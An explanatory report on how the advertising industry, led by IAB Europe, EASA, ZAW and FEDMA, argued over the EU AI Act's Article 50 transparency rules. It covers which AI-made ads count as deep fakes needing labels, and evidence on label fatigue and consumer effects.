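# IAB Europe and the advertising industry on the AI Act's transparency rules

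## What Article 50 requires and who speaks for advertisers

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, to mark the output of generative AI in a way that software can read, and to label deep fakes. These rules affect advertising because brands and agencies already use chatbots, image generators and synthetic faces. IAB Europe, the Brussels association for digital advertising, and several other advertising bodies tried to influence how the European Commission, the EU's executive, would interpret the article. Most of the argument was about which AI-made ads need a visible label.

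### The duties in one campaign

A coffee machine maker might launch a new model across the EU, with a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the machine. Its advertising agency might make a product photo with an image generator and a video in which a synthetic spokesperson, a realistic woman who does not exist, shows how the machine works.

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these roles to advertising. An agency that generates an ad is a deployer, but the animators and designers it employs are not separate deployers. A brand that only commissions the ad and lets the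 agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. So the coffee company would not have to label the video if it had left production to the agency. If it had ordered the synthetic spokesperson itself and directed how the agency used the software, it could well be a deployer, because the test is who decides on the use of the system. A company that builds its own generator and makes deep fakes with it is both a provider and a deployer.

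Article 50(1) requires the chatbot's provider to design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission reads that exception narrowly and does not extend it to helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for a human's. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or the word "assistant" alone is not. If the coffee company used a vendor's chatbot without modifying it, the vendor is the provider. If the company had a chatbot built for itself, or retrained an existing one and ran it under its own brand, the company is the provider.

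Article 50(2) applies to the product photo, and the duty again falls on a provider, here the company behind the image generator. Every synthetic image, audio clip, video or text must carry a machine-readable marking, such as metadata stored in the file or a watermark hidden in the content, and people must have some means of detecting it. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter what the user put in. Not every draft in an advertising production workflow needs a mark, as long as the final output has one. The agency has no duty under this paragraph, and a shopper would see no difference in the photo. Whether the photo also needs a visible label depends on whether it is a deep fake.

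The agency's own duty begins with the video. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that generates or manipulates a deep fake must disclose that it did so. The agency cannot rely on the video generator's marking in the file, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without a technical tool. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach each person no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet applicable accessibility rules. The video therefore needs a label at the start, and further labels where viewers are likely to join partway through.

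Ads also pass through many companies before anyone sees them. The European Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible when the ad reaches viewers, for instance through contract terms with distributors. Platforms and broadcasters that only carry the ad are not deployers, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve markings and labels. An agency outside the EU is not exempt if it intends the ad for viewers in the EU.

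Article 50(3) would apply only if the campaign used something like a billboard camera that guessed the mood or age group of passers-by from their faces. The deployer would then have to tell them that the system was in use.

Breaking any of these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum. An advertising group with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a small agency with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and people with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

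### Deep fakes, creative works and text

Under the definition in Article 3(60) of the Act, a deep fake is an image, a sound recording or a video that AI has generated or altered. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and people who see or hear it must be likely to believe, wrongly, that it is authentic or truthful. The Act's phrase is that it would "falsely appear" so. This wording matters to advertisers because it includes objects, so a picture of a coffee machine with no person in it can in principle be a deep fake. It also matters because it does not mention an intention to deceive. The advertising bodies and the Commission came to disagree mainly about how close the resemblance must be and what "existing" covers.

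A lighter rule applies where a deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work or programme. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, but may do so in an appropriate way that does not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The word "evidently" limits the rule to works that the audience can recognise as belonging to one of these categories.

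A separate, much narrower rule applies to text. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or manipulated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they need not disclose it if a human has reviewed the text, or an editor has controlled it, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission places ordinary ad copy and product descriptions outside the rule, but claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability may still be covered. The coffee company can use a language model to describe the machine's milk frother without disclosing it. If the model also writes that the machine is better for the climate, someone at the company or the agency should review the text properly, which takes more than a spell-check.

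### The Guidelines, the Code of Practice and the timetable

The Commission's Guidelines and a Code of Practice accompany the Act. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Act is binding, the Guidelines are a non-binding interpretation of it, and the Code gives its signatories a way to demonstrate compliance. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems* explains that the Guidelines cover all of Article 50, while the practical measures in the Code cover only machine-readable marking and the labelling of deep fakes and text, so the Code does not address the duty to disclose a chatbot.

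The Code has one section for providers, one for deployers, and an optional EU icon that deployers can use as a label. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count signatories' commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must show that its own measures are good enough, and the European Commission suggests comparing them with the Code's measures point by point. This gives a small agency without a legal department a reason to follow the Code even if it does not sign.

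The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with Article 50 due to apply two years later. The Commission began public work on the details on 4 September 2025 with a call to *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025). A public consultation ran alongside the call and closed on 9 October, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice*. The Commission released its draft Guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June. It published the final Code on 10 June and the final Guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before companies' duties applied on 2 August.

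The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed one Article 50 deadline for some providers. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a fourth paragraph to Article 111 of the Act. The new paragraph gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marking. Chatbot disclosure and deep fake labels were still due from August, so an agency had to label its synthetic spokesperson even if the generator it used was not yet marking its files.

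Deployers do not have to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August 2026, although the European Commission encourages them to do so where the effort is proportionate. The Commission does not expect anyone to alter packaging that is already printed. For text, the date of publication also counts, so an AI-written article on a matter of public interest that was written in July but published in September comes under the rule.

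### The advertising bodies

Of the bodies involved, IAB Europe has the widest membership in digital advertising. Its members are media, technology and marketing companies, along with the national IABs. In its *Report September 2025* (2025), IAB Europe counts 25 national associations, which together have more than 5,000 members, including advertisers, agencies, publishers and technology companies. IAB Europe therefore speaks both for companies with a provider's duties, such as a technology company that sells an image generator, and for those with a deployer's duties, such as an agency that uses it. It is a different organisation from the IAB in New York, called "the US IAB" below.

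IAB Europe's Policy Committee shapes the association's dealings with the EU institutions. *European Policy in Digital Advertising*, published by IAB Europe, lists Jacob Dexe of IAB Sweden, a national federation, as the committee's chair and Emma Ascroft of Yahoo as vice-chair. The association's AI Working Group, which brings together experts from across the industry, does more practical work. It surveys how companies use AI and is preparing a guide to writing prompts for advertising. IAB Europe argues against broad labelling in a separate white paper.

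The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA) coordinates the national bodies for self-regulation, in which the industry writes and enforces its own advertising rules. EASA says it is not a trade association, but it has an interest in defending self-regulation, which has less room wherever the law prescribes the details. In its contribution on the Code of Practice, EASA (2026) complained that the provisions' vague wording left advertisers with "significant legal uncertainty". It also reminded the Commission that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading consumers, already covers AI-generated advertising.

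ZAW is the umbrella trade association of the German advertising industry and represents commercial interests. FEDMA is European, like IAB Europe, but covers direct marketing, where companies address customers individually. The four bodies share many concerns about Article 50, but a position one of them takes is not necessarily shared by the others.

The industry's stake is hard to measure. In September 2025 IAB Europe (2025) published a survey by its AI Working Group in which 85% of companies said they used AI-based tools for marketing. The most common uses were targeting (64%) and content generation (61%). No respondent planned to cut spending on AI. Internal rules had not kept up. Although 68% of the companies had general guidelines on AI, only 43% had any for marketing and advertising.

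These figures come from nearly 100 responses, over half of them in German, so the survey is a weak guide to Europe as a whole. Even a random sample of that size would give the 61% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and IAB Europe does not describe the sample as random. Companies with an interest in AI may well have been more likely to answer. "Content generation" is also a much wider category than Article 50(4), since it can include ad copy that needs no label. The survey makes it plausible that generative tools were in ordinary use among IAB Europe's audience before the duties applied, but it does not show how many ads would need a visible label.

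Advertisers could contribute to drafting the Code, mainly through associations. The Commission invited AI providers, civil society organisations, academics and associations of deployers to take part. Six independent experts led the work, and the Commission puts the number of participants at over 187 in its questions and answers titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission reported in *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) that industry associations attended the opening workshops on 17 and 18 November 2025. EASA (2026), an advertising body, says it was "proactively involved from the outset of the process with the AI Office", the Commission department that ran the drafting, and that it pressed for solutions specific to advertising. This could mean that EASA joined a working group or that it lobbied from outside.

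By the end of July 2026, about 190 companies and organisations had signed the finished Code. The European Commission's examples of deployers include Bulgari, Lufthansa, Lenovo and the energy company Iberdrola, all of which are themselves advertisers.

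## IAB Europe's case against broad labelling of ads

IAB Europe set out its objection to Article 50 in a single paragraph of *Artificial Intelligence and Europe's Digital Advertising Frontier* (Wakefield, 2025), a white paper published on 3 July 2025, two months before the Commission opened its consultation on the article. Its acknowledgements list eight contributors from the association's AI Working Group: Google, Meta, WPP Media, Criteo, Verve, Adform, Scope3 and BVDW, the German association for the digital economy. Google and Meta sell advertising space and offer advertisers generative tools, so they have a stake in how AI-made ads perform and how readily advertisers make them.

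IAB Europe makes its case against broad labelling in the last of five recommendations to European policymakers. It accepts that transparency is essential to responsible AI, but warns that the labelling requirements "risk being too broad or unclear". It says AI-generated content in advertising is "often clearly fictional and under human supervision", so mandatory labels may be unnecessary there and could even backfire. Too many labels could cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them. They could also create an "implied truth effect", where people wrongly assume that unlabelled content is truthful. IAB Europe therefore wants duties that depend on context and risk, and that fit what users already understand.

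IAB Europe gives no data for any of these steps. It cites only a discussion paper on the deep fake duty that ZAW, the German umbrella association, published in May 2025. ZAW had already been lobbying on the point for some months. According to the Lobbyregister's *Abwägende und praxistaugliche Auslegung sowie Anwendung der Transparenzpflicht für Deepfakes* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, ZAW sent the economy ministry a 15-page submission on 5 March 2025. ZAW wanted clear guidelines that would prevent an excessive duty to disclose.

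In an AI chapter dated April 2025 in its yearbook, *Jahrbuch 2025*, ZAW put its complaint under the heading "Deepfake-Fatigue". It wrote that the Act left much open to interpretation about what to label and how, and that an excessive duty would be a regulatory shipwreck. It proposed that the industry's existing self-regulatory institutions work out practical rules within limits set by the Commission's AI Office. In its paragraph, IAB Europe shares the worries about fatigue and unclear rules but does not ask for self-regulation of labels. Elsewhere in the white paper, it mentions co-regulation for the sector in general terms.

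### IAB Europe's other submissions

The white paper is the only known statement of IAB Europe's views on labels. The association may also have given feedback on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act or responded to the Article 50 consultations of 2025 and 2026, but no such submission has been found.

Its other submissions from the period concern related laws. In October 2025 IAB Europe (2025) answered the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law, focusing on manipulative design, personalisation, influencer marketing and simpler regulation. In February 2026 IAB Europe (2026) commented on the digital omnibus, the Commission's plan to simplify EU digital law, and asked for a clearer definition of personal data. IAB Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement issued with other associations that month, is also about data protection.

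Several other bodies commented on the labelling rules in 2026. DIHK, the German chamber of commerce and industry, asked for changes to the draft Guidelines, including their treatment of deep fakes. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) voiced "significant concerns" about the same draft on behalf of associations from across the AI industry. FEDMA publicised a joint letter asking for longer grace periods for labelling. These documents show that IAB Europe's doubts were common in business, but they don't show what IAB Europe itself asked for.

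### Broad duties and fictional ads

The argument that the duties are too broad rested partly on a loose reading of the Act. ZAW's 2025 yearbook told members that they would have to label any image, sound or video that AI had created or helped to create. Article 50(4) covers such material only if it is a deep fake. ZAW's *Jahrbuch 2026* (2026) quoted the legal definition and reported that the association had lobbied to keep purely supportive uses of AI, such as ordinary retouching, outside the duty.

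The complaint about unclear rules was stronger. In April 2026, less than four months before the duties applied, ZAW was still waiting for the draft Guidelines, and the draft Code did not specify which uses of AI produce a deep fake. An agency planning an autumn campaign could not know which images would need a label. In Germany, a wrong guess can lead to a lawsuit as well as a fine from the authorities, because competitors and associations with the right to sue can seek an injunction.

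IAB Europe's point about fictional ads does little to support its conclusion, because the Act already leaves such ads out. In its practical guide, ZAW (2026) tells advertisers that they need not label cartoon characters, talking animals, mythical creatures or science fiction scenes, but should label anything viewers could take for a real depiction, even if the person or place does not exist. If most AI-made ads were clearly fictional, Article 50(4) would place very little burden on the industry. IAB Europe needs a different argument for realistic ads, which are the subject of the dispute.

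There are no figures on how many AI-made ads are realistic, but advertisers have a commercial reason to make them so. *Künstlich, aber wirkungsvoll?* (Perst, Schmitt and Schubart, 2026) summarises field data that Exner and colleagues published in 2025. In that data, AI-made ads did as well as conventional ones on click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) mainly when consumers could not tell that the images were artificial.

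Human supervision is a better reason to exempt text than images. The Act's exception for reviewed text does not cover deep fakes. Even if an agency makes sure that a synthetic spokesperson describes a coffee machine correctly, viewers may still believe that she is a real person.

### Label fatigue

egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines*, which media associations sent in June 2026, argues that labels on large volumes of harmless content would dull people's attention in the cases that matter most. It points out that the draft Guidelines themselves mention this risk, so the Commission shares the concern to some degree. The concern is plausible, and the advertising industry knows the problem well. Usability researchers coined the term "banner blindness" in the late 1990s to describe web users overlooking banner ads.

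FEDMA, the direct marketing association, supports the same claim with an analogy. In its op-ed *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026), published the day after the duties began to apply, it recalls that a decade of privacy notices and cookie banners left people clicking without reading. But people click on a cookie banner to get rid of it, because it blocks the page until they make a choice. An AI label in the corner of an ad requires no action, so the analogy is limited. People might well stop seeing the label, but through habit rather than annoyance, and experience with cookie banners is little help in predicting how fast that would happen or how many labels it would take.

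The study by Perst and colleagues offers limited evidence about how much attention people pay to labels. They showed 68 people an ad for a package holiday in Crete for ten seconds, with a note at the bottom right of the picture saying that it was AI-generated. When they asked what people remembered, only 17 of the 68 (25%) mentioned the note or anything like it. Some of the others may have seen it but not thought it worth writing down. The label was small, and the price and destination were more interesting. Fatigue from this study's labels cannot explain the result, since each person saw only one.

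An experiment on label fatigue would have to show people many ads over days or weeks, vary the share that carry labels, and check whether people still notice a label when it matters. Neither IAB Europe nor FEDMA cites such an experiment. Until someone runs one, fatigue is a reasonable worry about rules that lead to very many labels, and nobody can say whether Article 50(4) will lead to that many. A label's size and placement may matter as much as the number of labels.

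### The implied truth effect

The implied truth effect has experimental support, though from a different setting. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied warnings on false news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, some participants saw headlines with warnings on some of the false ones, while a control group saw no warnings. The warnings slightly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants also rated headlines without a warning as more accurate than the control group did, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which removed the ambiguity of a missing warning.

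Unlike those warnings, which showed that fact-checkers disputed a claim, an AI label shows only how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. People also know that advertisers want to sell them something, so they may not trust an unlabelled ad as they would an unlabelled news item.

A study of AI labels on images comes closer to Article 50. For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, including researchers from the German cybersecurity centre CISPA, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. They paired true and false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe claims shown with AI-generated images, whether the claims were true or false. Where labels were in use, people also found false claims with human-made images more credible. This result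 is close to what IAB Europe predicted and is the best evidence for its case. However, the study tested possible misinformation, and it is unclear whether the effect is as large in ads for a holiday or a coffee machine.

Even if the effect carries over to ads, it is at least as much a problem for a narrow labelling duty as for a broad one. It arises when only some of the doubtful content is labelled. Under a narrow duty, more AI-made images would circulate unlabelled, and people who had learned to look for labels would mistake more of them for photographs. A broad duty would leave fewer AI-made images unlabelled, although deceptive content made by people would still seem more credible without a label. The effect is therefore a reason not to rely on labels as a guide to truth under either duty.

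IAB Europe's two psychological claims are also in tension. A missing label can suggest that content is genuine only to people who notice labels on other content, not to those who have stopped noticing them. Both effects could occur at the same time, among different viewers or at different stages, but each weakens the other.

### Informing consumers and losing sales

IAB Europe's argument is about how labels affect consumers, but much of the research measures how they affect advertisers. A label can reduce sales because it tells people something they want to know, or leave sales unchanged because nobody reads it.

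The figure the industry cites most readily is a 31.5% drop in an ad's click-through rate from disclosing the use of generative AI. A click-through rate of 1%, for example, would fall to about 0.69%. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* that the US IAB relies on this finding, from NYU's business school, to argue against labelling everything. IAB Europe does not cite it in the white paper.

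A loss of that size would matter to any advertiser, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore labels. Those who clicked less had presumably noticed the disclosure and changed their minds because of it. Perhaps they cared whether the picture was real, or perhaps the word "AI" made them suspicious of a good offer. The US IAB's Caroline Giegerich raises the second possibility in Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* when she mentions connotations "from inauthenticity to manipulation". Researchers cannot tell which happened from click-through rates alone. They would have to ask viewers what they concluded from the label and compare their answers with the facts.

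The holiday study by Perst and colleagues found no comparable loss. They recruited 144 Instagram users in Germany aged 18 to 34 and assigned them at random to two versions of the ad. One used a real photograph, and the other a nearly identical AI-generated copy with the label. The average ratings were very close:

| Measure | Real photo (76 people) | Labelled AI image (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the ad (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.83 |
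| Credibility (1–7) | 4.20 | 4.34 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Intention to buy (0–10) | 2.68 | 3.00 |

Neither these differences nor those in how well people remembered the ad were statistically significant. That is mildly good news for companies that plan to label their ads, but the study was too small to settle much. The researchers had aimed for 385 participants and recruited through personal and university networks. Based on the published figures, the true effect on the intention to buy could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 1.1. Perst and colleagues warn that a lack of significant differences does not prove the two ads equally effective.

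Another weakness of the design is that the AI image and the label always appeared together, so an attractive image could have offset any harm from the label. A third group, shown the AI image without a label, would have separated the two effects. The label may also have mattered to those who noticed it. The 17 people who mentioned it reported an average intention to buy of 1.94, compared with 3.35 for the other 51. A simple test would find that gap statistically significant, but the researchers did not plan the comparison, the group is tiny, and people who remember such a label may have been more sceptical to begin with. However, the 17 trusted the ad slightly more than the others did.

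Perst and colleagues summarise other experiments that found negative effects. Baek and colleagues (2024) found that disclosing AI images in charity appeals made the appeals less credible and people less willing to donate. One of those disclosures was in bold red type. Belanche and colleagues (2025) found that AI images of hotels made people less willing to book or recommend the hotels. *Transparency without trust*, from the German market research institute NIM, also describes a small but consistent preference for human-created content.

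Together, the results suggest that how much a label weakens an ad depends on the label's prominence and the ad's purpose. A discreet note on an atmospheric holiday picture may have almost no effect, while a bold notice may considerably weaken an appeal for donations, where people want to know that the suffering is real. Advertisers therefore have a motive to prefer the discreet note, but most viewers in the holiday study did not mention it.

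### The case for labels and FEDMA's reply

The argument for labels is based on preventing deception. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice* (2025) gives the purpose as helping companies detect and label AI content and keeping users informed. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes the common goal of the Article 50 duties more fully, as reducing identity fraud, disinformation, manipulation and scamming, and enabling people to make informed decisions about what they see. On this view, a label on a video ad for a coffee machine is effective if viewers learn that the woman in the ad does not exist, whether or not they then buy the machine.

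Surveys suggest that consumers want this information. In a 2024 survey about the fashion brand Mango's AI-generated models, which Perst and colleagues cite, 81% of respondents called for mandatory labels on AI content, while 54.3% said they were still loyal to the brand. IAB Europe's own white paper includes a BVDW survey of 2,507 people in Germany, nearly three quarters of whom would avoid an AI product if they could not see how the AI worked, though that question was about products, not ads. People who ask for labels in a survey may still overlook them in practice.

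The think tank interface's *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* calls disclosure a useful first step that does not sufficiently protect people or society from the risks of AI persuasion. It asks the Commission to acknowledge those limits and to update the Guidelines as research develops. IAB Europe also doubts that labels do enough, but it wants fewer of them.

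In its op-ed, FEDMA accepts labels for deep fakes that mislead, impersonate or manipulate. For everything else, it argues, regulators should ask whether content is misleading rather than whether AI was involved. It points out, correctly, that a deceptive ad made entirely by humans needs no AI label. It also objects that a nearly binary label cannot distinguish a fully generated video from a lightly edited one, and that compliance burdens small firms more than large technology companies.

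Some of its examples are poor. FEDMA suggests that advertisers may have to disclose AI that resizes an image, checks the grammar of a marketing text or smooths the cuts in a video. None of these would normally create a deep fake, and the text rule does not cover ordinary ad copy. The burden on small firms is real, but it varies by task. Under ZAW's guidance, the letters "AI" or "KI" are enough for a label, and advertisers may, but need not, explain which part of the ad AI produced. Deciding which ads need the label, and keeping it visible when software resizes an ad for dozens of placements, is likely to take more work than adding it.

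FEDMA's main argument is harder to dismiss, because a truthful ad can contain a deep fake. Suppose the synthetic spokesperson says only accurate things about the coffee machine. If the test is whether buyers are misled about the product, she needs no label, and the EU's law on unfair commercial practices already covers ads that do mislead them. Article 50(4) still requires a label, because viewers would take her for a real person. Experiments on clicks and purchases cannot settle whether people are entitled to know that she is synthetic even when it makes no difference to what they buy, which is the point in dispute.

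## When an AI-made ad counts as a deep fake

A synthetic spokesperson in an ad needs a visible label if it counts as a deep fake, so advertisers' duties depend on how one reads the definition in Article 3(60). EASA (2025) proposed a reading in a contribution of 13 November 2025 for a working group on the Code of Practice, while IAB Europe's white paper did not propose one. EASA argues that an ad is a deep fake only if it contains AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video, resembles an identifiable thing that exists, and deceives people. The limit to images, audio and video is undisputed. The European Commission rejected the requirement that the thing be identifiable, and it takes a broader view of deception than EASA.

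### Resemblance to something that exists

EASA reads the Act as requiring a label on a realistic picture only if a specific person, object, place, entity or event is "undoubtedly identifiable" in it. A generated image of an ordinary kitchen or a typical customer would not need one. EASA bases this partly on Recital 134, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which describes deep fakes as content that "appreciably" resembles existing subjects. EASA takes "appreciably" to mean a strong and striking resemblance. It also relies on the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deep fake, which it reads as excluding invented subjects.

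The word "appreciably" gives EASA little support because it describes how close the resemblance must be, not whether the subject must be unique. A generated espresso machine can look exactly like the ones in people's kitchens without being any particular model. The European Commission also requires a high level of similarity and tells deployers to compare the image objectively with its subject, looking at distinctive features.

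EASA's better argument rests on the word "existing". In ordinary language, a woman who has never lived is not an existing person. The European Commission nevertheless takes the word to mean "realistic", and includes anything that "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality", because the rule is meant to reduce deception. An invented doctor who recommends a food supplement can mislead patients as easily as a copy of a real one. But if legislators had wanted to cover everything realistic, they could have left out "existing".

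The Court of Justice might therefore side with EASA one day. In *AI transparency in advertising*, an article on the May draft, the law firm Gleiss Lutz sees some room for a well-reasoned alternative to the Commission's reading but expects the Guidelines to influence enforcement significantly. An agency that relies on EASA's reading in the meantime is taking a risk.

### False appearance

EASA argues that the word "falsely" makes deception a requirement, so an ad that deceives nobody needs no label. It cites the 2021 impact assessment, in which the Commission called the planned transparency duties "minimal" and intended them for "cases where people might be deceived", namely chatbots and deep fakes. It also points to the usual meaning of "deepfake", which is fake footage of a recognisable person doing or saying something that never happened.

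The impact assessment is weaker support than it looks, because it also mentions chatbots. A provider must disclose that its chatbot is an AI, even if the chatbot answers every question about a coffee machine correctly, because people might be deceived into thinking they are talking to a human. A truthful ad with a synthetic spokesperson can deceive people in the same way. The usual meaning of "deepfake" doesn't settle the matter either, since legislators chose a definition that includes objects and places.

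The European Commission agrees that content must be capable of deceiving or misleading people, but says it can mislead them about its authenticity or its truthfulness. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including in how it was made, and truthful if its facts are right. The Act joins the two with "or", so misleading people about either is enough. The advertiser's intentions do not matter. The Commission also keeps this test separate from the one in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so complying with consumer law does not settle whether an ad needs a label.

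A photorealistic ad is more likely to count as a deep fake, but it may fall outside the definition if, in context, its audience does not expect it to be authentic. Unlike chatbot providers, deployers cannot assume an average viewer. An ad that would fool children or elderly people may count as a deep fake if they are a foreseeable part of its audience. An agency therefore has to be more careful with an ad on a public website than with the same ad in a newsletter for engineers.

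### Four ads compared

The two readings lead to clearly different results for only one of these four ads:

| Ad | EASA's reading | European Commission's final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Talking mice selling cheese | No label | No label |
| Real car in front of a generated background | No label, unless the background shows an identifiable place and deceives people | No label, unless the ad is likely to mislead people about the car |
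| Avatar of a celebrity | Label | Label |
| Photorealistic person who does not exist | No label | Label, if viewers would take the person for real |

The European Commission gives the example of mice arguing about cheese in human language. Real mice exist, but viewers know that they do not talk. EASA would exempt cartoon mice because they are unrealistic, and photorealistic mice because nobody could identify a particular mouse. But if the advertising agency also generated the cheese and made it look better than what is in the shop, that part of the ad could be a deep fake under the Guidelines.

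The car ad needs no label under the Guidelines as long as it does not mislead people about how the car looks, what it can do or how they can use it. A generated coast road is decoration, but a generated mountain track that the car could never climb would probably be misleading. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the approach focuses on the advertised product rather than the scene around it.

In its account of a television interview, the University of Vienna gives a property listing with an AI-furnished living room as an example of content that needs a label. That is easy to defend, because the room is part of what the buyer is paying for. But the university also says that companies must label photorealistic AI content wherever they distribute it, which goes further than the Commission does.

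EASA and the Commission agree that realistic AI depictions of celebrities should normally be labelled, but they may differ if a footballer licenses his face and approves the script. The Commission counts digital replicas of real people as persons, and the footballer never gave the performance, so the ad would normally need a label. EASA also wants no label where there is no deception, and it does not explain which principle takes priority. A label does not make the ad lawful in other respects. In its *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, Gleiss Lutz warns that even a labelled AI testimonial may be unfair if it still suggests that the celebrity endorses the product.

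The main disagreement is about invented people, such as the coffee machine's spokesperson. Under EASA's reading, she needs no label because there is nobody to identify. But the European Commission expressly counts "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" as persons. Gleiss Lutz concludes that even an anonymous synthetic voice could be a deep fake if it sounds real. ZAW (2026), which had lobbied against an excessive duty, advised its members on 20 July to label realistic but invented people, citing the Guidelines as the reason.

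An AI-generated pedestrian behind the car is harder to classify. The Commission treats removing a passer-by from a picture as a minor edit, but gives no example of adding one. An agency could reasonably argue that a blurred figure on the pavement doesn't change how viewers see the ad, but that argument would be much weaker if the figure were admiring the car.

### The retailers' letter and the final text

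Retailers worried more about product images than about synthetic people. In *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), a letter of 18 June to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, EuroCommerce objected to the draft Guidelines on behalf of retailers and wholesalers. It wanted the deep fake duty to cover only content with a genuine risk of deception, and asked for clear thresholds, examples from the sector and a transitional solution for low-risk content. It did not ask for a blanket exemption for commercial content. It warned that companies would otherwise label so much that consumers would stop paying attention.

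EuroCommerce gave the example of a shop that generates an image of a living room to show off a sofa. It objected that the draft ignored intention, and argued that commercial content should not count as a deep fake unless someone intended it to mislead, impersonate people or undermine fundamental rights. It cited a glossary from the Act's preparatory documents that describes deep fakes as making someone appear to do or say things they did not. Like EASA's appeal to the usual meaning of the word, this argument conflicts with the broader definition that legislators adopted. A test of intention would also make little sense for viewers, who see the same picture whatever the retailer meant.

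Under the final Guidelines, a retailer that uses AI only to replace the background behind a real sofa is less likely to have made a deep fake. The European Commission says that replacing a background for clearly aesthetic purposes is likely to have only a minor effect on how people see an ad. But an AI-generated image of the product itself can be a deep fake if it misleads people about the product, for instance by making it look "more appealing or with improved quality than in real life".

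Read literally, that example could cover a great deal of advertising. Food stylists have long made burgers look better than the ones customers get, and those images don't need a deep fake label if they were made without AI. However, the Commission also lists cosmetic adjustments and enhancements among the edits that may be too minor to matter. A retailer probably doesn't need to label a photo of the sofa that it has only brightened, but probably does if it uses AI to generate a sofa with thicker cushions than the real one.

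The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) included the examples of the mice and the celebrity, but not the car or the misleading product image. The draft treated colour correction, background extensions and rescaling in product ads as minor. The final text adds replaced backgrounds and arrangements of existing products to these, and extends the passage to packaging. It also gives more weight to context and limits the relevant audience to people the deployer can reasonably foresee.

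Other changes are less welcome to advertisers. Besides the product image example, the Commission now says that "persons" includes personal characteristics such as a voice or a way of behaving. The draft referred to invented people as subjects that "can exist or could have existed", and the final version only adds "plausibly". The European Outdoor Group, a trade body, concludes in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* that the Commission largely kept its approach and made it more detailed.

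The car example closely resembles EuroCommerce's sofa example, but EuroCommerce may not have prompted it. EuroCommerce wrote two weeks after the consultation had closed, and other business groups had also asked for changes. The Commission says that comments on the draft informed the final text, but it does not attribute particular changes to anyone.

### The lighter rule for creative ads

For ads that do count as deep fakes, EASA asked for the lighter rule on "evidently creative" works, under which a label must not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. It described advertising in general as "evidently creative", which seems to imply that every ad should qualify.

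The European Commission decides case by case, and a commercial purpose does not automatically stop an ad from counting as a deep fake. The Commission's draft would have excluded content that "serves primarily an informative or commercial purpose" and is recognisable as such. Almost every ad exists mainly to sell something, so very few would have counted as deep fakes under that wording, though the Commission accepted in the draft that some might. The final text excludes only content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial. Gleiss Lutz still gives the test as "primarily" in its update on the final Guidelines, which is the draft's wording.

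A perfume ad that tells a love story with a digitally rejuvenated actor might now qualify, if viewers can easily see that it is fiction. A plain demonstration will not qualify, and the European Commission rules out both a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers and a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, if the latter focuses solely on what the product does. The influencer example is new in the final text and closely matches the coffee machine video. Putting the spokesperson in a comedy would not necessarily help, because the ordinary rule applies when a deep fake is both informative and creative.

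Advertisers gain less from the lighter rule than the argument over it might suggest, because even the perfume ad would still need a label.

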